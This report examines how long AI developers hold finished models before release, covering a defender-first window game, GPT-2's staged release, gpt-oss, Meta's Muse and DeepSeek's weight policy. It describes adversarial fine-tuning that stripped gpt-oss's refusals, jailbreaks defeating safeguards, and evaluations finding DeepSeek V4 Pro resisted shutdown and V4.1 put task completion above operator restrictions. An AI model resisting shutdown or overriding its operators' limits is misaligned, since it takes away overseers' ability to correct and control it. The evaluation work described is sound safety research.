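Project Glasswing is an example of a defender-first window, a period in which people who protect software have a new model and attackers do not. The idea comes from how security researchers handle software flaws. A researcher who finds one usually tells the maker privately and waits, commonly 90 days, before publishing it, so that the maker can repair it before most attackers know about it. AI weakens this arrangement because an attacker with a capable model may find the same flaw independently. A developer can restore some of the defenders' head start by controlling who gets the model first.

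In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues tried to calculate how long such a window should last. They built a game between an AI laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first and chooses the number of weekly rounds, W, during which only the defender has the new model. The attacker uses the previous generation until the window closes. The laboratory can also release the model to both at once (W = 0) or withhold it from both for all 48 rounds.

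The defender and attacker then race over one or more software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users install the patch gradually over the next nine weeks. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then do damage every week until users are protected. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also study it to work out what the flaw was. The chance that a step succeeds in a given week depends on the player's AI model.

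The laboratory picks the window with the highest payoff:

U(W) = u(W) − c × W

Here u(W) is the defender's expected result, which is negative because it counts damage and the defender's own work as losses, and c is what the laboratory loses with each week of delay. Landolt and colleagues solved the race for every possible window, working backwards from the last week, and compared the payoffs.

No one has measured the weekly probabilities in real attacks. To estimate them, Landolt and colleagues gave benchmark results and system cards to a panel of five simulated security experts, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. For Mythos Preview, the panel's average estimates were 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for writing an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing one. For Opus 4.6, they were 22% for finding a flaw and 14% for writing an exploit.

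The window helps because a defender with Mythos Preview can, on average, ship a patch before an attacker with only Opus 4.6 can find a flaw and write an exploit. The expected wait for a step is one divided by its weekly probability, so the defender would need about ten weeks and the attacker nearly twelve. An attacker who also had Mythos Preview would need only about seven. The ten weeks do not include the time users take to install the patch, so some damage is still likely.

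In the full game, giving both sides steadily better models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 but barely changed the defender's result. Landolt and colleagues therefore argue that defenders benefit from being ahead of attackers and gain little when both improve together.

For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the median best window was 12 rounds, or 84 days, assuming a single flaw (10th to 90th percentile: 9 to 15 rounds). With two flaws, the best window doubled to 24 rounds, or 168 days. Landolt and colleagues redrew the panel's estimates 150 times to allow for its uncertainty, and some defender-first window was best in 95% of the draws.

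The evidence for having a window is stronger than the evidence for its length. Landolt and colleagues had no data on what a week's delay costs a laboratory, so they tried a range of values and chose one from the middle of the band in which the best window is neither zero nor the longest possible. A higher cost would have produced a shorter window. They took the nine weeks for installing patches from an industry average and did not check it against any particular rollout. They also warn that the conversion from rounds to days is approximate. The doubling from one flaw to two is another reason for caution, since real defenders deal with far more than two flaws and the game was too complex to solve for more than three.

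The defender in the game can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can. The attacker cares only about causing damage and ignores the cost of attacking, so the game gives an upper limit on harm. Landolt and colleagues argue that neither simplification changes the case for a window. A more serious omission is competition between laboratories, which they leave to future work. If another company releases an equally capable model during the window, attackers can use that model instead of the previous generation, and the first company's delay hurts it without protecting anyone.

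The model also gives a longer best window for weaker AI systems. For the step from GPT-4o to OpenAI's o4-mini, the median was 25 rounds, or almost six months, about twice the figure for Mythos Preview. This is probably because a weaker system takes longer to get through each step, so defenders need a longer lead to produce a patch. Few people would have advised OpenAI to hold back o4-mini for that long, so the calculation is a poor guide to which systems should have a window.

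Partners had Mythos Preview for 63 days before Fable 5 appeared, at the lower end of the one-flaw range and far short of the two-flaw result. But Fable 5 did not close the window as the game defines it, because its classifiers kept the strongest hacking abilities from the public. In Landolt and colleagues' model, the laboratory can control only timing, and they name such safeguards as a possible extension. They also report that Mozilla used its early access to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

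Since June, Anthropic has relied more on safeguards than on a waiting period. It launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day and gave defenders the less restricted version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the same arrangement for the next model in the class.

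## Llama, gpt-oss and Muse

OpenAI and Meta have both kept some models closed and published the weights of others. Since both companies are American, comparing their open and closed models helps separate the effect of openness from that of nationality. The dates give little sign that they hold open-weight models for less time than closed ones, as they would if openness alone made developers release sooner.

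### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published it in four sizes, smallest first. The version with 124 million parameters (the values that make up a model's weights) came out that month, the 355-million version in May and the 774-million version in August. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported that OpenAI released the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

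OpenAI had already trained the largest version of GPT-2 when it announced the model, and by August four outside research groups were studying that version. OpenAI's accounts of those months describe research on the model and no further training. An announcement is usually a poor starting point for measuring a hold, but here it gives a sound minimum of 264 days, longer than the seven months between GPT-4's pre-training and its launch.

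Releasing GPT-2 from the smallest size to the largest let OpenAI see how people used each version before it published the next. In August it planned to release the largest within a few months, but wrote that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change this. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's texts out of ten. The largest version scored 6.91 and the next one down 6.72, which made OpenAI more willing to release the largest. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's texts, but the company thought a detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate to work at scale. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

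The last months of this hold probably gave little protection. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other organizations released larger language models before November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

### What Meta's Llama cards support

Meta published weights for its Llama models from February 2023 until 2025. The model cards give release dates and some facts about training, enough to work out the longest time Meta could have held each model before release.

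| Model | Weights published | What Meta stated about training | Longest interval this supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | training ran from January to July 2023 | 17 days after the end of the stated window |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | largest model still in training on 18 April 2024 | 96 days |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 5 April 2025 | pre-training data ends in August 2024 | about eight months |
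| Llama 4 Behemoth | not published | still in training on 5 April 2025 | no release to count to |

Meta could have held some Llama 2 models longer than the figure suggests, because it gave one training window for several sizes, and the window appears to include fine-tuning as well as pre-training. It could have finished one of the smaller models in the spring and kept it until July. Meta was also delaying an open-weight model for safety testing as early as 2023. It explained in its Llama 2 paper that it held back the 34-billion-parameter model because it had not had time to red-team it sufficiently.

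Commey's delay of zero days for Llama 3.1 runs from the announcement to the release of the weights, so it doesn't measure how long Meta held the finished model. That hold could have lasted up to about three months. The upper limit for Llama 4 is even looser, because it starts from the data cutoff and includes all later training. None of these dates provides a minimum, so Meta may have released any of the three models within days of finishing it.

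Meta announced Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, in April 2025, before finishing its training. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that Meta had postponed the release to the autumn or later because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta still had not released it by August 2026. The Llama 4 models were the last open weights Meta had released before that month, according to *Muse Glimmer* (2026), a review by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

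Meta reportedly delayed Behemoth because the model was too weak for its size, so the delay should not count as a safety hold or as evidence that Meta was hiding a strong model. But Meta did use Behemoth internally, to train the smaller Llama 4 models by distillation. One of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected closed laboratories to do roughly this, though Meta was then publishing weights for all its main models.

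### The postponements of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of reasoning models, on 5 August 2025. They were its first language models with published weights since GPT-2. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in the spring that an open-weight model would come within months. OpenAI planned the release for June, postponed it to July, and then postponed it again without setting a new date.

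Altman said the second delay would give OpenAI time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. His reason, as quoted by Silicon UK, was that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." Aidan Clark, who led the team, said OpenAI wanted a model it was proud of "along every axis". The company was also reportedly trying to beat other open-weight models on performance. Safety was probably a real reason for the delay but may not have been the only one.

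OpenAI released gpt-oss between 36 and 65 days after its June target. This delay does not measure the hold, because a company can miss a target while it is still training the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) does not give a date for the end of training, but it gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, so the hold was less than about 14 months.

OpenAI had a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, at least 25 days before it published the weights. The nonprofit SecureBio evaluated versions of the model for OpenAI. OpenAI's paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) says that SecureBio's comparison left out Kimi K2 because Moonshot released that model after the analysis was complete. Moonshot released Kimi K2 on 11 July 2025. The paper also says that all its evaluations used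 a near-final checkpoint.

### The adversarial fine-tuning test

Anyone with the weights of an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, so the usual tests of the version planned for release are not enough. OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity, then measured how dangerous it had become.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of several million dollars. The attacker could train gpt-oss further but could not build a similar model from scratch. OpenAI played this role with the reinforcement learning system it uses for its reasoning models.

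The researchers began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it performed no worse on general benchmarks. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

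Training made the model considerably better at the biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. It scored one point above OpenAI's o3 on one of OpenAI's benchmarks and below o3 on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. In SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser.

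The cybersecurity training made little difference. The model still scored below o3 on professional-level challenges and, without hints, failed every exercise in a simulated network. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, which training on hacking exercises did not fix.

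OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after this training. OpenAI also concluded that the release would add little to the risk from existing open-weight models, because on most biology tests at least one of them already scored about as well.

That second conclusion is harder to assess, because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model. The paper acknowledges that the comparison therefore underestimates the worst that the other open models could do. Correcting this would make gpt-oss look less dangerous relative to its rivals, which would strengthen the case for OpenAI's decision. But the tests could have missed dangers, because the training data was small, the software around the model was simple, and the researchers did not restore the hazardous biology data that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. An attacker could also apply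 better methods to the same weights years later.

METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release, along with SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. METR did not test the model or judge whether OpenAI should publish it. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it acted on 11 of the three reviewers' 22. METR still had one important objection, that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds in advance but did not share them, so outsiders can check the scores but not how OpenAI drew its conclusion from them.

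The postponement also changed OpenAI's assessment of how much risk gpt-oss would add. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was stronger. Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking then came out during testing, and OpenAI found both competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. The release therefore looked safer after a few weeks, although the model had not changed. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level this way, each adding only a little to the last.

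### gpt-oss beside GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss. METR's access to GPT-5 indicates that OpenAI held it for at least 28 days before offering hosted access, and the SecureBio evidence indicates that it held gpt-oss for at least 25 days before releasing the weights. Both figures are minimums, so the true holds may differ by months, but these dates offer no evidence that OpenAI held the open model for longer.

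The clearer difference is in what OpenAI was willing to release. In July 2025 it began treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology and sold it with safeguards. It released gpt-oss after concluding that no attacker could push the model up to High. gpt-oss was about as good as o4-mini and generally weaker than o3, both of which OpenAI had been selling since April. OpenAI could not withdraw the weights once they were published, and it dealt with this mainly by releasing a less capable model.

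### Whether irrevocable release calls for a longer hold

Altman's remark points to a general argument for spending longer looking for problems in open-weight models before release. A developer can correct or switch off a closed model after launch, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it can't do this to weights that people have downloaded.

The argument works only if the developer can learn or fix something in the extra time. OpenAI did so with gpt-oss, adding a new biology test and more data for the adversarial fine-tuning after its reviewers commented. Once a developer has run the tests it knows, waiting longer reduces the risk much less. The developer can't test for attack methods that nobody has invented yet, and these may be the main reason to worry about weights that stay public for years.

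A longer hold can also slow down the wrong people. Commey compares sophisticated attackers, who may steal or distill a model or find a substitute elsewhere, with defenders who have fewer ways to get one. If a group finds substitutes at a rate λ per year, the chance that it has one after t years of restriction is:

1 − e^(−λt)

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders. At these rates, about 6% of attackers and 5% of defenders have a substitute after a 25-day hold. After 264 days, the length of GPT-2's hold, the figures are 50% and 40%. A hold of a few weeks therefore gives attackers almost no advantage over defenders, and the objection becomes serious only when the hold lasts many months. The rates are assumptions, though, and Commey finds that the best policy depends heavily on such assumptions.

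Amateur attackers, by contrast, have few other routes to a capable model, so open weights would give them nearly its full benefit. Commey also adds a one-time penalty for open release because nobody can recall the copies. Both points favour holding the weights back, but neither determines for how long, and if the penalty would be the same next year, waiting only postpones it.

A developer could use the time better by offering hosted access first. It could then see how people misuse the model while withdrawing it is still possible, and decide later whether to release the weights. This holds the weights back longer without making ordinary users wait. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 by releasing the smaller sizes first, although it could not have recalled those once they were out.

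### Muse

Meta moved in this direction in 2026, though it didn't present the change as a staged release. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) announced Muse Spark on 8 April as the first model from Meta's new Superintelligence Labs. The public could use it on Meta's website and in its app, and selected customers got an API preview. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* described it as the company's first model without open weights.

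Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay with the launch arguing for American open models, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026). Meta distilled Glimmer from Muse, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Glimmer scored 35 on Artificial Analysis's combined index of benchmarks, compared with 57 for the closed Muse Spark 1.2. Artificial Analysis had access before the release, so Meta held the finished model for at least a short time.

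Futurum's *Meta Reopens Its Models* reported that Zuckerberg also gave Meta's independent board authority over the safety criteria for releasing models. If the board uses this power, how long Meta holds future models before release could depend partly on people outside its management.

On the same day, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026). But by early September, it had released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

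Meta published an open-weight Muse Spark on 15 October, 66 days after the promise. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that it has 816 billion parameters, about 27 times as many as Glimmer. Meta calls it Muse Spark Open. The name does not show which closed version it came from, and the time from hosted access to weights depends on that version. The dates below for versions 1.1 and 1.2 come from the developer site Tenten.

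| Closed version | Hosted release in 2026 | Days until the open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | 190 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | 98 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | 71 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | about 2 September | about 43 |

Version 1.2 is the natural guess, because Meta had promised to release its weights. But Meta built the open model specifically for coding and for agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, and may have trained it further for that purpose. If so, part of the gap was development time. Even the shortest interval in the table is almost four times the eleven days Moonshot took with Kimi K3, so an American open-weight developer was slower here than a Chinese one.

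Meta already had a stronger model when it released Muse Spark Open. TRT Haber's *Meta yeni "açık ağırlıklı" yapay zeka modeli Muse Spark Open'ı tanıttı* reported that the open model came only days after Meta announced its newest closed one. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) identifies the closed model as Muse Wonder, which Meta intends to keep proprietary. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. OpenAI gave the same security reason for gpt-oss, but Meta used it to justify keeping its model closed indefinitely.

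Zuckerberg also said in a post on 15 September that Meta had delayed Muse by several months for safety testing and security reviews, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He did not name a version. He is very unlikely to have meant the Muse Spark 1.2 weights, because Meta had promised them only five weeks earlier. If he meant the original Muse Spark, the delay came before April. If he meant Muse Wonder, it was probably still going on when he wrote.

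The claim is difficult to check, and it helped Zuckerberg's argument that each laboratory can set a safe pace for itself. Meta may also have kept training the model during the delay of several months, so it may have held the finished version for less time than that. But if the claim is right, Meta's longest stated safety delay was for a closed model, which it could have changed or withdrawn after launch.

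## DeepSeek from R1 to the December 2026 policy on withholding weights

DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, became famous for releasing its models quickly and openly. But V4 came 16 months after V3, and chipmakers reportedly had a version of it weeks before the public did. In December 2026, DeepSeek adopted rules that may keep the weights of its strongest models private.

### V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, opening hosted access and publishing the weights on the same day. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Pre-training took about 2.66 million chip-hours, or 54 days if every chip ran without a break. The company did not publish the start or end date of pre-training.

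DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it widely known, on 20 January 2025. It had put R1-Lite-Preview on its chat website on 20 November 2024 without publishing the weights. The preview was a different model, which DeepSeek made from a smaller base model than the V3 base it used for R1. The 61 days between the two releases therefore don't measure how long DeepSeek held back R1's weights.

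Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave R1's training time in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which Nature published eight months after the model's release. The team first trained R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, for 198 hours on 512 chips. R1 then took about 80 hours on the same number of chips, bringing the total for the two runs to less than 12 days.

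These figures limit how long DeepSeek could have held R1. DeepSeek gives July 2024 as the knowledge cutoff of V3's base model. If pre-training began on 1 July and the reasoning runs followed without a gap, R1 would have been ready around 5 September, and DeepSeek would have held it for about 137 days. This is an extreme case because it leaves no time for data preparation, failed runs or experiments. If the reasoning runs began only after V3 came out, the hold was at most 13 days.

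The true figure is probably much closer to 13 days than to 137. DeepSeek wrote in the V3 report that it had used an internal R1 model to produce some of V3's fine-tuning data, so a model with that name existed before 26 December. That model was probably an earlier version, because DeepSeek later reused some of V3's fine-tuning data to train the R1 it released. DeepSeek must therefore have finished the released version after assembling that data, which would have been late in V3's development. This evidence sets no minimum, so DeepSeek may have released R1 within days of finishing it.

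### The reported delay of R2

DeepSeek never publicly set a date for R2, the expected successor to R1, so the claim that R2 was late depends on unnamed sources. Reuters reported in February 2025, citing three people, that the company had planned to release R2 by early May and now wanted to release it sooner. In May, DeepSeek released only an update to R1.

The explanations for the delay also come from unnamed sources. The Information reported in June 2025 that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was not satisfied with R2's performance, and that Chinese cloud companies might not have enough Nvidia chips to serve a popular new model. In August the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to base R2 on Huawei's chips, run into technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's (recounted in Jackson, 2025, *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*).

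Of the reported explanations, only the chip shortage would have given DeepSeek a reason to hold a finished R2. If training on Huawei's chips failed, there was no finished model to release. If Liang was unhappy with the results, DeepSeek may have had a trained model but judged it too weak to release, much as Meta reportedly did with Behemoth. The reports could all be true if they describe different months, and DeepSeek has not confirmed any of them.

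Jackson suggests that Huawei later succeeded where DeepSeek had failed, because Huawei and Zhejiang University used Huawei chips to make a version of R1 that met Chinese content rules. This is weak evidence against the Financial Times' account, because Huawei's engineers further trained a model that DeepSeek had already built, which takes far less computing than building a new one.

### V4

Reuters reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers early access to V4. According to two unnamed sources, they got a head start of several weeks to adapt their software to the model. The American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD got no early access, although developers normally share important models with both companies before release and DeepSeek had previously worked closely with Nvidia's engineers.

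DeepSeek opened a public preview of V4 on 24 April. Even if Reuters published its report on the last day of February, a version of V4 existed at least 55 days before the preview. The longest minimum hold in the 2025 record of OpenAI or Anthropic was 28 days, for GPT-5. This comparison may overstate the difference, because the closed laboratories' evaluators mostly received models close to the final product. A chipmaker can do much of its work with an early version, since its software depends more on the model's structure than on the exact values of its weights. DeepSeek could therefore have continued training V4 until April.

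Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei responded to Reuters, which could not establish why Nvidia and AMD were left out. Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, thought the move was probably part of a Chinese government effort to put American hardware at a disadvantage in China. A senior US official, also unnamed, told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced chips in apparent violation of export controls. The official expected DeepSeek to claim that it had used Huawei chips.

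Preparing V4 for Huawei's chips could explain part of the wait. People had expected the model around the Lunar New Year, 17 February, and it arrived 66 days later. Bajarin said that AI coding tools had cut the time needed to make software run well on a chip "from months to weeks", so this work could explain a delay of several weeks but is unlikely to explain the 16 months since V3. DeepSeek updated V3 and R1 several times in that period, and most of it was probably ordinary development.

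The general release followed in August as V4 Pro 0813. The number appears to stand for 13 August, which would put the general release 111 days after the preview. DeepSeek must have kept working on the model during that time rather than holding a finished one, because outside testers found the August version substantially safer than the April one, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. The hold on the April version ended with the preview, but it is not known when the hold on the August version began.

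### Safety tests and when they appeared

DeepSeek mentioned safety training in its January 2025 paper on R1 but published no safety test results until the Nature version on 17 September, 240 days after the model became available to download. Parameter's *DeepSeek flags safety bypass risks in open AI models* reports that R1 and V3 scored slightly above average in a safety comparison with models such as OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but that DeepSeek considered R1 "relatively unsafe" without added risk controls. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, led every model to give more harmful answers, and the open models were the most vulnerable.

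DeepSeek must have run at least part of this comparison after releasing R1, because Anthropic did not release Claude 3.7 Sonnet until 24 February 2025. The company may have run other tests earlier, but the published results cannot show that it knew how R1 compared with its competitors on safety when it released the weights.

In the same paper, DeepSeek advised developers who build services on open models to adopt "comparable risk control measures", Tech360.tv reported. This put much of the responsibility on people DeepSeek could not supervise. A company that downloads R1 can add filters like DeepSeek's, but someone who wants harmful answers has no reason to.

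DeepSeek's release of V3.2 in December 2025 still came with little information about safety. DeepSeek said the model competed with those of the leading American developers but was slightly behind them. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety testing before release in the system card, and said that if DeepSeek had skipped the tests, it was "extremely irresponsible". It also said V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous.

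DeepSeek may have tested V3.2 without publishing the results, as Transformer acknowledged. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* had reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that the company ran internal tests for such risks. That makes it more likely that DeepSeek did some testing, but it doesn't show which models the company tested or whether the results ever delayed a release.

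DeepSeek went further with V4 Pro 0813 and paid for an outside evaluation. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) appeared in late November, more than three months after the release. Concordia, a safety consultancy in Beijing, designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto them, and the two agreed on the fee in advance. But Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI* reports that Concordia has also signed formal cooperation agreements with DeepSeek, MiniMax and Huawei.

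Concordia found that V4 Pro had only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its developers, but that it resisted attempts to shut it down in some tests. Some of the findings were unfavorable to the company that paid for them, which is some reassurance about Concordia's independence. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) stresses another result, that the model's safeguards were fragile when testers tried to get around them, particularly in cybersecurity. The safety gains since April therefore protect ordinary users much better than they restrain a skilled attacker.

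A different Beijing company, Fangcun AI, assessed the next version, V4.1. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports that V4.1 came close to leading closed models in several areas of safety, but sometimes prioritized finishing a task over its operators' restrictions. Global Times is a state newspaper and Fangcun sells safety services, so both had reasons to present the results constructively.

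Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, also pointed out that open weights give outside researchers more to examine. Once DeepSeek publishes a model, nobody needs the company's permission to test it, whereas METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But researchers who rely on the published weights can find problems only after DeepSeek can no longer recall the model.

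### The December 2026 policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from very capable models. The fullest account is *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), on the Chinese technology site Zhidx. DeepSeek's 12-page document covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. For each area, DeepSeek will assess what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

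DeepSeek's approval to offer a model on its website or through its API does not cover publishing the weights, which the company will decide on separately, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). The decisions are separate because the filters in the online service are not included with the weights.

Each model gets a level in each of the four areas, based on how it compares with two reference sets, one of open-weight models and one of the most advanced models available.

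| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight reference model | The model passes the applicable safety evaluations |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the frontier reference models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without service filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval from DeepSeek's ethics committee |
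| L3 | At or above the frontier reference models | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval from the committee |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek has decided it must not reach. For a model at L2 or L3, staff compare the risk that remains after all safeguards with the red line. DeepSeek may publish an L3 model's weights only if the remaining risk is below the line by a margin that the company has recorded internally. If it finds the remaining risk of a model at any level unacceptable, it will not go ahead with the release, and may pause it, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

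The levels do not depend on a model's general ranking. A model that trails its competitors on most benchmarks could still reach L3, which triggers the strictest rule, if it is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities.

Tests without service filters show how a model behaves for someone who runs a downloaded copy. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) and *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (TechNode, 2026) report that every model intended for open release must undergo these tests. 程 lists them among the conditions for L2, which leaves some doubt about how thorough they must be at L1.

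Turning off the filters is a milder test than OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss, because the model keeps the refusals it learned in training. DeepSeek says it will favour safeguards that still work after release, but 程 mentions no requirement to fine-tune a model for harm and measure the result. Without such a test, the company could underestimate what a determined attacker would be able to do with the model.

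### What the policy binds DeepSeek to

The policy's firmest commitments are procedural. DeepSeek must assess weights and hosted access separately, get its committee's approval to publish weights at L2 or above, and stop a release when it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. It also promises a model card with every general-purpose model. The card must confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, summarize the results, including any from outside evaluators, and explain the release decision, requirements that V3.2's system card would not have met.

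DeepSeek leaves itself far more freedom on the substance. It bases the red lines mainly on expert judgment and a still-developing international discussion, according to a passage of the policy quoted in the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. It has set no numerical safety margin that an outsider could check, and it keeps the record of the margin internal, so the public will depend on the reasons DeepSeek chooses to put in the model card. At L2, DeepSeek must consider a staged release but need not carry one out.

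The committee that approves releases is also part of the company. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, who come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. They can invite outside experts when necessary. 刘 doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (每日经济新闻, 2026) reports that DeepSeek calls the policy an internal framework. Outsiders therefore have no means of enforcing it.

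The reference models could matter more than any of these gaps, because they improve over time. If DeepSeek finishes a model that is better at hacking than any open-weight model, that model is at L2, but it falls to L1 if Moonshot or Alibaba then publishes a stronger open-weight model. An L3 model can drop to L2 in the same way when closed laboratories improve theirs. DeepSeek could therefore qualify for easier conditions by waiting, and the policy may sometimes lengthen holds even when the company does no further safety work.

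The argument for relative levels is the one OpenAI made for gpt-oss, that the release would add little to existing risk. It has the same weakness, because small additions can accumulate. DeepSeek at least requires its staff to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, but 程 does not report how much the cumulative figure affects the decision.

The policy's conditions, as 程 and 刘 describe them, include no minimum testing period. A model at L1 could still go from the end of training to a public download in days, as R1 may have done. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, and it has not named any model that it intends to keep closed. Exame quotes the company as saying that the question is rarely whether to release a model but "por qual canal e sob quais condições" (through which channel and under what conditions).

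Even so, this is a retreat from what Liang reportedly told investors in July 2026. АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* quotes Russian retellings in which he called open source an unshakable principle and said DeepSeek would open even its most powerful models. The quotation is second-hand and translated, so the exact wording is uncertain, but an unconditional promise to open the strongest models is incompatible with the rule for L3.

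Outsiders will see the policy's effect if DeepSeek offers a model on its website and publishes the weights later or not at all. They will learn much less if the company delays both the website release and the weights, or removes a dangerous ability before anyone outside has used the model.

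## Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba

Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, has made the clearest first-hand claim of a hold close to zero. In ChinaTalk's *The Z.ai Playbook*, a podcast interview from 21 November 2025, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert asked how long Z.ai takes to release a model after training it. Zixuan Li, the company's head of product, answered, "Get it out fast. We open source it within a few hours." Nine months later, Z.ai withheld a model's weights for about two weeks because of the model's hacking capabilities. Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent also became more cautious in 2026, but mostly by weakening models before release or keeping their weights private, neither of which lengthens a hold.

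### What "a few hours" measured

Li said staff finish training, "do some evaluation", and then publish the weights, so the evaluation takes place within those few hours. Z.ai did not send models to benchmark companies before release. Li said it needed only its own benchmark results and perhaps a technical blog post for a launch. He would have preferred a week, so that hosting companies, benchmark companies and the makers of coding tools could try the model first. Instead he had to tell partners, some of whom might be asleep, that a new model was coming in two or three hours.

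That complaint makes the claim more believable, because Li runs Z.ai's partnerships and API services and dealt with the short notice himself. But he was describing the company's usual practice and gave no dates for any model. Willison's *GLM-4.5* records that Z.ai put three versions of that model on Hugging Face when it launched, which fits Li's account but doesn't show when training ended.

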